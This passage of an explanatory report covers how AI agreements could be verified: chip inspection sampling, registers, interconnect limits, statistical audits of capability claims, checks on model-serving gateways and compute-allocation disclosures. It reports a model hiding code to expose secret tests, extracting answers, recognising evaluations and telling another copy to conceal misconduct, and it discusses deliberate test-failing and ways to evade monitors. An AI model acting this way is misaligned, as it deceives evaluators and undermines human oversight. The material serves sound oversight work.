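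Spreading the work over fewer or more chips hardly helps the prover. If it uses a tenth of the chips for 300 days, each inspection is less likely to hit one of them, but there are ten monthly samples instead of one, so the probability of detection only falls from 90% to 89.6%. If it uses ten times as many chips for three days, only 26% of them save a snapshot, but that is still 9,900 incriminating chips instead of 3,600, and the same 62 inspections would catch the run with more than 99% probability.

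### Smaller runs and larger stocks

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, with the number of chips needed worked out from his assumptions.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish it in 30 days | Inspections a year in a stock of 100,000 | Inspections a year in a stock of 10 million |
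|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 220 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM, Google, 2022) | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,820 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 million | Run not possible | 58 |

Shavit used the same method to estimate the staff for a worldwide inspection regime. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, more than five times the stock of 2022, with each chip three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the regime would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

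This 2023 estimate was for a stock of chips that did not yet exist, but it is easy to update because the number of inspections depends only on the stock's total computing power and the size of the run. Shavit's assumptions imply about 7.7 inspectors per million H100s, or the equivalent in faster chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, which alone would have required 12 to 15 more inspectors. A hypothetical world stock equivalent to 100 million H100s would need about 770.

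If the verifier raises the size of run it looks for as fast as the stock of chips grows, the number of inspectors stays the same. But the danger may depend on what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates of a roughly threefold improvement each year. At that pace, a verifier who wants to catch models of a fixed ability needs three times as many inspections each year as the year before, even if nobody builds another chip.

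### A rate without an end

Inspecting a chip can only reveal runs that started before the inspection, and the prover can start an undeclared run the day after a clean inspection. The verifier therefore has to choose an inspection rate and maintain it for as long as the rule applies.

The sampling rate can be lower if the aim is only to deter. In the earlier example of a prover who fears exposure, a detection probability just above 25% was enough, which here means sampling eight chips a month instead of 62. However, a prover who expects the inspections to end in June can wait until July to start an undeclared run.

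Each month's sample also reduces doubt about earlier months without extra work, because the fingerprints stay on the chips after a run ends. A run that finished in March and had a 10% chance of escaping detection that month has only a 1% chance of escaping both the March and April samples, provided that the chips and their logs still exist. Waiting is risky, though, because once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without leaving any trace on the chips. To interrupt a run before it reaches the limit, a verifier can look for runs a fraction of that size, which takes correspondingly more inspections.

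### The register, the logs and the concentration of training

Sampling works only if the register is complete. In Shavit's example, a prover with 3,820 unregistered chips could finish the run in a month, and one willing to wait a year would need only 314. To rule out the year-long run, the register would have to be accurate to within about 0.3% of a stock of 100,000 chips.

Shavit would start the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. An international body would monitor their production lines and follow each batch through cutting and packaging until the finished chips have an owner. If a batch disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which are hard to detect and can each be small if several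 train a model together. They note that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

Random inspection can then find registered chips that are no longer where they should be. If a prover has moved 314 of its 100,000 chips to a hidden site, a request to see 62 random chips has an 18% chance of including at least one of the moved chips, and a year of such requests has a chance of about 90%. Inspection cannot find chips that never entered the register, which include many of the hundreds of thousands sold by 2023. Governments may be unable to locate some of these. Shavit concedes that these older chips limit how small a run the scheme can detect.

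Sampling also depends on the logs working. Inspectors can miss a run if the chip maker has hidden a way to switch off the logging. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this type from Intel and AMD. The transcripts are another weak point, because Shavit knows of no proven way to detect one that a well-funded prover has forged to fit a real snapshot.

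Some chips would have to be exempt from logging, because data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Exempting 1% of the stock in the example would leave 1,000 chips without logs, enough to complete the run in less than four months.

The third assumption is that large training runs stay concentrated on chips that the verifier monitors. They are concentrated at present because training needs fast connections between chips. An H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. The scheme still covers a run spread over several data centres if all the chips are on the register. But the verifier may miss a run split between companies if it looks at one company at a time. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each contribute 382 chips to a joint run,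 62 inspections at one of them have only a 20% chance of exposing it. Making 62 inspections at each of the ten restores the chance to about 90%. Shavit therefore suggests that an international verifier treat all provers as one.

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect such splitting from records they mostly keep already. Their method flags any job that is large or fast enough to be training, or that moves enough data between machines. It then adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they follow one another or exchange data. A customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but cannot make it use less computation than the training needs. Seferis and Fist have not tested the method, and they say it would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, because there would be too little traffic to connect them. They cite experiments that cut communication about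 500-fold, though with only 32 chips and models of up to a billion parameters.

### Six layers and their readiness

Later proposals add ways to find violations without relying on the chip's own logs. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. Shavit's snapshots are an example of a chip security feature.

| Layer | How it could expose an undeclared run | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues |
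|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they compute | Versions exist, but current ones are unlikely to withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings indicate more work than the prover declared | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
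| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report the run | Ready to implement, with precedents, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Employees give themselves away | Simple, with precedents, but dependent on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies find the site, the people or their messages | In use for other purposes and possible without the prover's consent, but of uncertain effect |

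The technical layers would be slow or expensive to complete. If the security features in existing chips prove too weak, the chips will need replacing, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors are cheaper but imprecise. The hidden run in Shavit's example uses 3.8% of the prover's monthly compute, so an electrical power reading with a 5% margin of error could miss it.

Employees can already report violations, and a large run involves many of them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people it is 33%. The 2% is invented, and a state would choose its 20 people for their loyalty, which would probably make them less likely to report. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to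 take over some of the work, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

The verifier can try to make undeclared training impractical with interconnect limits, which cap the data that can pass between groups of chips. Groups that answer users' requests work normally under the cap because they mostly exchange text with the outside world, whereas groups that train a large model together have to share their weight adjustments after every step. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to all other chips.

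Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype under the supervision of Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used four chips in two machines and measured the traffic between the machines. Ordinary training produced one to three gigabytes a second, while answering text requests averaged about ten kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 0.7 megabytes a second, the closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte a second.

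They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for many steps before it shares its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A hard cap would be less effective against this method than the alarm was. At one megabyte a second, ten terabytes would take about 116 days to transfer, but 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours.

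Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines. The software also reads the traffic only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts until an hourly total triggers a second alarm. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the traffic limit and would need an exception. They did not test methods that train only a small part of the weights, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts and mostly runs inference. Both need less traffic than the training they measured.

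If the limits worked, Shavit's sampling would require fewer inspections. If 80,000 of the 100,000 chips sit behind limiters and cannot usefully join a large run, the hidden run has to use 3,820 of the other 20,000, and 12 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching it. Inspectors would also have to check the limiters, but one limiter can cover a whole group of chips.

### A second layer or a larger sample

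Suppose that the current sample misses a run on registered chips with probability *m*, and that a share *b* of possible violations lies in the sample's blind spot, for example on unregistered chips. Inspecting more chips can raise the overall probability of detection by at most (1 − *b*)*m*. An independent layer that detects any violation with probability *d* raises it by

*d* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*].

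With 62 chips a month, *m* is 10%. If *b* is 30%, sampling another 62 chips raises the chance of detection by 6.3 percentage points. A whistleblower programme with a 40% chance of exposing any violation would raise it by 14.8 points, so the programme is the better choice unless it costs more than about 2.3 times as much as the extra inspections. If the two cost the same, the programme is worth choosing only if its chance of exposing a violation is at least 17%.

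The result is different for a verifier that has so far inspected only six chips a month, because its sample misses 80% of the runs on registered chips. Another 62 inspections would raise detection by 50 percentage points, compared with 34 for the whistleblower programme, so at equal cost the verifier should enlarge the sample first.

A fixed *b* is appropriate for a verifier who does not know which route the prover will take. A prover who knows the scheme will prefer unregistered chips if it can get them, which pushes *b* towards 100%. More inspections then add almost nothing, while the second layer adds its full 40 points.

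These gains depend on the second layer not failing for the same reason as the first. Interconnect limits do not help against unregistered chips, since nobody can attach a limiter to a chip they don't know about. Employees, intelligence agencies or factory records might reveal such chips. If the logs are in doubt, power sensors or network taps are a better second layer because they do not rely on the chip's firmware.

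Layers can also protect each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to defeat the security features needs people to find a weakness, alter the chips or change a design at the factory, and any of these people might report it. A whistleblower programme therefore makes the chip logs harder to sabotage, a benefit the formula leaves out.

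## Testing a claim about what a model can do

To find out what a finished model can do, an auditor has to give it tasks and score the answers, because even a complete and accurate record of the training run does not show this. Suppose a developer declares that its model cannot write a working attack on a certain type of server. If the model writes one during a test and the auditor confirms that it works, the declaration is false, however many other attempts failed. If every attempt fails, the auditor knows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and amount of computation used in the test, and someone with a better prompt might still get it to write a working attack.

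Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Repeating a test is no substitute for elicitation, because the results apply only to the set-up the auditor used. After 45 failures in 45 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model succeeds in at most 6.4% of attempts with that set-up. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, that limit falls to 1%.

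Even with the same set-up, an auditor can miss a rare success that a criminal would probably get. If the model writes a working attack once in 500 attempts, an auditor who makes 45 attempts has a 91% chance of seeing none, while a criminal who makes 2,000 attempts has a 98% chance of getting at least one. The parties therefore have to specify the tasks, tools, number of attempts and success rate in the claim before anyone can say when testing should end.

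### Stopping on a streak

Suppose the developer declares that its model refuses at least 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack. Each request the model answers counts as a failure. In an ordinary significance test, the auditor fixes the number of requests beforehand, say 20, and rejects the claim if a model that meets it would be unlikely to fail at least as many times as this one did. A model that refuses exactly 90% of requests has a 4.3% chance of failing five or more times in 20, so an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the claim rejects it at five or more failures.

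Suppose the auditor repeats this calculation after every request and rejects the claim as soon as the result is unlikely enough. Two failures in the first three requests would be enough, or three in the first eight. A model that refuses exactly 90% of requests then has a 9.1% chance of being wrongly rejected within 20 requests, about twice the risk of the single test, because each check is another chance to reject it through bad luck. With no limit on the number of requests, a wrongful rejection is eventually certain. A developer who runs the tests and stops while the score looks good makes the same mistake in its own favour.

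Fixing the number of test cases in advance solves the problem but suits AI audits badly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that people who test AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases, and that they choose each case and decide when to stop based on the results so far. The paper examines what an auditor who works this way can validly conclude.

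### A bet against the claim

An auditor can test a developer's claim with an e-process, which treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of evidence and bets it against the claim. After each test, the auditor divides the probability of the result if the claim is false in a specific way by its probability if the claim is barely true, then multiplies the evidence by that ratio.

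In the example, the auditor bets that the model refuses only 60% of requests instead of the required 90%. A failure has a probability of 40% under the first rate and 10% under the second, so it multiplies the evidence by 4. A success has probabilities of 60% and 90%, so it multiplies the evidence by 2/3. Five requests might go like this:

| Request | Result | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
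| 1 | Failure | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Success | 2/3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Failure | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | Success | 2/3 | 7.1 |
| 5 | Failure | 4 | 28.4 |

The auditor may reject the claim once the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of rejecting a true claim. With α = 5%, the bound is 20, so the auditor can stop after the fifth request.

The guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops, because the bet is fair when the claim is only just true. At a refusal rate of exactly 90%, the average factor is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, and at a higher rate it is below 1. So if the claim is true, the evidence can't grow on average, whatever the auditor does. If the evidence had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor who always stopped there would end with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with a fair bet.

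The bound limits only the chance of rejecting a true claim. An auditor who initially gave a 10% probability to a refusal rate of 60%, and a 90% probability to a rate of 90%, would give the lower rate a 76% probability after these five results. To decide whether another request is worth its cost, the auditor still needs a prior and a value for detecting a false claim.

The choice of 60% also matters. If the model refuses 60% of requests, the auditor needs roughly ten requests to reach the bound. If it refuses 80%, the claim is still false, but the evidence tends to shrink because the auditor has bet on a much worse model. An auditor who had bet on 80% would reach the bound after about 70 requests on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version in which the auditor updates the bet from earlier results. Another version spreads the stake over many possible starting points, since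 an auditor may need time to find where a model is weak.

### Two hypotheses and a search budget

A model can meet a target on average and still fail badly on one kind of request. Zhou and colleagues call this a failure mode: a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of all use, and on which the model's average score is below the required level. Their audit tests two hypotheses at once:

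- The model's hypothesis is that there is no failure mode. If the auditor rejects it, the model has failed the audit.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of searching will settle on a failure mode within *m* tests. If the auditor rejects it, the model has passed this audit.

The number *m* is the exploration budget. The auditor can reject the model's hypothesis at any time, but must wait until the budget ends to test the other one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better. Suppose two audits have identical results up to the test before *m*, but the auditor is about to find a failure mode in the first and there is none to find in the second. The auditor cannot tell the two apart from the results so far, so a rule that often gave an early pass in the second audit would do so equally often in the first.

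After *m* tests, the auditor starts a new bet in which successes raise the evidence. If the required rate is 90% and the auditor bets on 98%, each success multiplies the evidence by 1.09 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. A pass then takes 36 successes in a row, and a single failure means 19 more successes are needed. Three failures in a row are enough to reject the claim. With *m* = 40, a pass takes at least about 75 tests.

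Zhou and colleagues advise a larger budget where the risk is high or the failure mode may be rare. They also suggest setting *m* to the number of attempts a typical user would make. For a dangerous ability, a better choice would be the number a determined attacker could make, which may be far more than any auditor can score by hand.

### What a pass covers

For their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated models that answered 448 graduate-level science questions. Some of these models were weak in chemistry. In the worst version they got 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions right, and in the mildest 60% to 77%, against a required 85%. An automated auditor could not see each question's subject, but it learned from each scored answer where the next error was likely and checked there. It found the weakness far more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance. An auditor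 who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 answers. The researchers conclude that such audits can sometimes end after as few as 20 observations, but only if the weakness is pronounced and the auditor knows, or quickly learns, where to look.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers in 88% of cases overall, above the 83% that the researchers required. But agreement fell below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories, and was only 58% in the worst. The adaptive auditor again concentrated on the weak categories, and rejected the system faster than any other auditor except one who knew those categories beforehand.

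The auditors with fixed plans often passed a defective model. Formally, this was not an error, because when a model has a failure mode that a particular auditor would never settle on, the model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis are both false, and rejecting either one is correct. A pass then means only that this auditor's search found nothing.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass covers the whole system if the budget grows without limit and the auditor's search would eventually settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. No real audit has an unlimited budget, and nobody can tell from the results alone how good the search was. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

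The definition of a failure mode also limits what a pass shows. In the experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of use, so a dangerous ability that appears in one request in a thousand would not count. And if the auditor writes the test questions instead of drawing them from real use, a pass applies to what the auditor thinks that use looks like.

### When the evidence never reaches a bound

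All these tests assume that the answers come from the model the developer declared. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a way to check this for gateways, companies that pass users' requests on to other companies' models. A gateway could save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model. In the paper's method, IRIS, the auditor asks the model for random digits or coin flips. Each language model departs from randomness in its own way, so the auditor can score how unusual an answer would be for the declared model.

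IRIS normally fixes the number of queries in advance, after a cheap trial on known models, so that a client knows the price of the audit before it starts. Zhang and colleagues also tried an e-process with a limit of 200 queries and a 5% error rate, on streams in which 30% of the requests went to a substitute model. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a model of another size from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a more distinct model. It detected both substitutes more than 99% of the time. When every request went to the substitute, about 8 and 17 queries were enough, respectively.

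In the hard case, the "substitute" was the same model at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The evidence reached the bound in only about 1% of the streams, and the others ran to the limit of 200. Zhang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to an indeterminate audit. They used the temperature change, which they don't count as fraud, to see what the test does when there is almost nothing to detect.

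An indeterminate result is easy to mistake for a clean one. Honest streams triggered an alarm 0.45% of the time, so the probability of no alarm in 200 queries was 99.5% under honest service. It was 99% in the hard case, where someone had changed the temperature, which makes the absence of an alarm almost no evidence about whether that happened. If either of the two detectable substitutes had served 30% of the requests, the probability of no alarm would have been below 1%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against that substitution.

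An auditor can often tell in advance that a test will be inconclusive. In a trial with 17 commercial and open models, Zhang and colleagues excluded 54 of 272 possible pairs because the test could barely tell the two models apart. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as models from the same series.

The size of the violation can cause the same difficulty. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) test whether a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, treats two groups differently by more than a permitted margin. Their auditor stops when it finds evidence of compliance or of a violation, or when it runs out of queries. It often ran out before reaching a verdict on systems close to the margin. Seeing the system's internal scores as well as its decisions saved many queries in some settings but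 helped little near the margin.

The parties should agree in advance on how to treat an indeterminate result. If it counts as a pass, the developer benefits from a weak test and has little reason to give the auditor better access. If it counts as a violation, honest developers close to the limit will fail. A compromise is to require a different kind of test and keep any restriction on the model in place until that test is done.

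### A measurement beyond its range

More queries would have helped in cases near the margin. They would have helped little when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

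The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
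|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Repeating the runs would have made each row more precise but would not have settled which row to use. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Because the tasks take a day at most, a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation. To measure horizons that long, METR would need longer tasks and an environment that is harder to cheat in.

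METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, since the decision depended on whether the model was far ahead of its predecessors, not on its exact horizon. But OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied the scores, and relying on the trend meant assuming that there was no sudden jump, which is one of the things an outside test should detect.

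METR publishes its measurements on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns there that it may measure some models late or skip them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of 6 October 2026, the last logged update to the page's data was on 8 May. The page can therefore lack entries for several months of new models.

An auditor can sometimes keep a measurement within the range of the existing tasks by requiring a higher success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The 80% horizon, the length of task that the model completes four times out of five, is about 70 minutes, with an interval from 27 to 170 minutes. The first interval extends beyond the longest tasks, but the second is well within their range. The existing tasks may therefore be good enough for longer if a decision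 depends on what a model can do reliably, but they will become too short sooner if the concern is a rare success.

### How much elicitation is enough

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to running it in OpenAI's own agent software. This access removes ordinary reasons for a low score, such as a model refusing a task it could do or handling unfamiliar tools badly. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the score depends on the set-up as well as the model.

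The inference budget, the amount of computation the model may use to answer, is part of the set-up. A larger budget allows longer reasoning or more attempts. An auditor could raise it in steps and watch whether the score levels off. For example, a model might solve 20% of the tasks with the smallest budget, then 32%, 38% and 41% as the auditor quadruples the budget three times. The gains are 12, 6 and 3 percentage points. If they keep halving, the score will approach 44%.

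Whether the auditor can stop depends on where the limit is. If the rules restrict models that solve 60% of the tasks, increasing the budget further is unlikely to change the decision. If the limit is 45%, one slightly larger gain would change it, so the auditor should continue. The auditor also has reason to continue if the score is far below the limit but still rising steeply, because it is not yet clear where the score will end up.

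A plateau in the model's score applies only to the methods the auditor varied. If better prompts have stopped helping, a new tool or further training on similar tasks may still raise the score. Before ending the test, the auditor should therefore have tried each kind of help that the people of concern could obtain. If outsiders can reach the model only through a company's service, this includes good prompts, common tools and many attempts. If the weights are public or could be stolen, it also includes further training.

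The auditor also needs evidence that its team can elicit hidden abilities. To test this, a developer could train an ability into a test model and then teach the model to show it only in response to a secret phrase. If the team cannot elicit this known ability without the phrase, its failure to find one in the declared model is weak evidence that none exists. Staged violations test other checks in the same way.

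At present, the release date often determines when testing stops. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given point whether evaluations are sufficient. An auditor who runs out of time can still report the most recent gain in the model's score and the kinds of help it did not try giving the model. Readers can then tell whether the score had levelled off or was still rising when time ran out.

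### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

If a model can recognise tests and fail them on purpose, this weakens a negative result more than a positive one. A working attack still proves the ability, whatever the model believed when it wrote it. But suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks, recognises 95% of the tests and deliberately fails those. It then succeeds in 3% of tests, so the auditor needs 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a single success, compared with four if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognises and fails every test,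 more attempts won't reveal the ability. This is a realistic danger because test tasks often share a format.

An e-process lets the auditor stop at any time and draw a valid conclusion about how the model behaves in tests. Extending that conclusion to the model's behaviour elsewhere requires an assumption that the method does not check.

Audits of gateways face a simple version of this problem, because a dishonest gateway could recognise IRIS's requests for random digits and send only those to the declared model. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that looks for answers made up only of zeros and ones. It caught 78% to 100% of the answers to the plain request and to reworded versions. When they asked for the same digits inside a line of a device log, the filter caught none, and eight answers were still enough to identify each of five commercial models. They concede that a gateway that can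 recognise the purpose of a request, and not just its form, remains an open threat. A capable language model is more like such a gateway than like the simple filter.

The auditor can also look directly for signs of recognition. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to OpenAI's reports of incidents during internal use. The faults METR learned about were fairly overt, which it took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. It credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its reasoning look good, since that would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

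METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Fewer findings are therefore a reason for an auditor to stop only if there is separate evidence that the model has not become better at hiding its faults. METR says tests before release cannot provide this evidence, because getting it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

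### Changes that reopen a finished test

A test result applies to one model in one set-up, and both will change. An auditor can carry an earlier result over to a new model, as METR did in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already found that small further developments of models like GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI research dangerously or to let a model copy itself and operate independently. It applied this finding to the new model because it saw no changes relevant to these risks in what the model could access, its architecture or what its training rewarded. It also measured a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend.

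The auditor should test the claim again after a significant change in access, architecture or training, or if the trend breaks, since METR's forecast for later models depended on the trend continuing. A developer who knows these conditions could describe a large change as a small one, so the auditor should measure each new version, as METR did, even if a full evaluation is unnecessary.

A company can also change how it runs a model after the test. Zhang and colleagues compared three openly available models, each offered by several companies. In 14 of 15 comparisons between two providers of the same model, the answers were measurably different, in some cases apparently because one provider stored the weights with less precision to save money. An auditor who tested one provider's version therefore cannot assume the others are identical, although such differences do not show that the model's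 abilities have changed. A few dozen queries can reveal whether a difference exists, and the auditor needs to repeat the capability tests only if it does.

An auditor may also need to retest a model that has not changed. If somebody publishes a better way to elicit an ability, or if computation becomes much cheaper, the old score may understate what users can now achieve with the same weights. An incident in real use may reveal an ability that the test missed. If investigators find that the model recognised the test or cheated on it, the auditor has to reconsider the old results, including the favourable ones.

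A better test is also a reason to measure again. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals, which suggests that the earlier results had not depended much on the old tasks and software. But METR had previously published estimates for 33 models. It left out some of the others because they were no longer publicly available, and some because they would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. An auditor who may want to retest a model should therefore require the developer to keep the tested weights and the software and settings needed to run them.

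## Repeated audits of how companies use their compute

A company can change how it divides its chips between research, safety work and customers every week, so an auditor has to check the division repeatedly. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that frontier AI companies report this division regularly and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, released the proposal in November 2026. Lifland reports medium confidence in its arguments.

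The aim is what Lifland calls pacing, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A government could, for example, cap AI research and development (R&D) at 10% of a company's compute. Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that auditors can't see. If the limits covered only training runs, researchers could keep improving their software. The accumulated improvements might then cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed, or a rival might steal them.

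The auditor has to confirm that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no hidden compute. These are the same correctness and completeness checks as before, but the auditor now repeats them every cycle.

### From job logs to a disclosure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time, the user and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). R&D jobs also need a record of their code and datasets, and of the AI agents that started them or that they started. For inference, the log gives the model and the number of tokens. It includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.
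2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. The company publishes the resulting allocation, perhaps every two weeks.
4. A third-party auditor verifies it.

In one example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 21%, including 2% whose results the company later uses for training. Safeguards against misuse take 4%, other R&D takes 4%, and 7% is idle. In another example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities R&D takes only 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

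The length of the cycle matters if a cap applies to average use over the cycle. Under a 10% cap on a quarterly average, a company could use all its chips for capabilities R&D for nine days. With a two-week average, it could do so for only 34 hours.

Classifying jobs is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also serves safety. They concede that they can't give a precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't greatly advance its capabilities with compute that isn't counted as capabilities work.

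AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal, would avoid much of this judgement by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that did capabilities research with that compute would be using its own resources to produce results its competitors could also use. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier to settle. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety research to avoid revealing it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it, perhaps to 25%, if the arrangement works.

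### Thirty projects every two weeks

Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to contain:

- the overall allocation of compute;
- the methods that the company used to estimate it and the auditor used to check it;
- possible mistakes, discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error rate;
- the ratios for converting between types of chip;
- descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, which the company or auditor draws at random in proportion to their compute.

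If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capabilities work, the detection formula gives a 96% probability that 30 independently drawn descriptions would include at least one such project. If only 1% did, the probability would be 26% in one cycle, but 84% over six cycles with fresh draws. A recurring audit can therefore use a small sample each time, as long as the violation also recurs.

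Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from its description. If half of these projects sounded like safety research, the 96% would fall to 79%. The auditor should draw the sample and check the descriptions against the code, because a company that did this itself could choose harmless projects or make the others sound harmless.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in documents where misreporting has consequences. Companies would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later use financial disclosures or new regulation with real liability. Dean and Larsen expect this to prompt many internal checks, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not lying. But executives might still lie, and staff might conspire without their knowledge.

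Dean and Larsen worry most that companies might label capabilities work as something else or do work on other companies' compute. Both can happen without explicit deception, when staff find ways to make the figures look better. The AI Futures Project describes one version, in which an outside firm uses a company's public model to generate training data and sends the data back. The firm would appear in the company's log as an ordinary customer. The log audit would miss this, so sampling more jobs would not help much. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and an auditor could check contracts and payments for violations.

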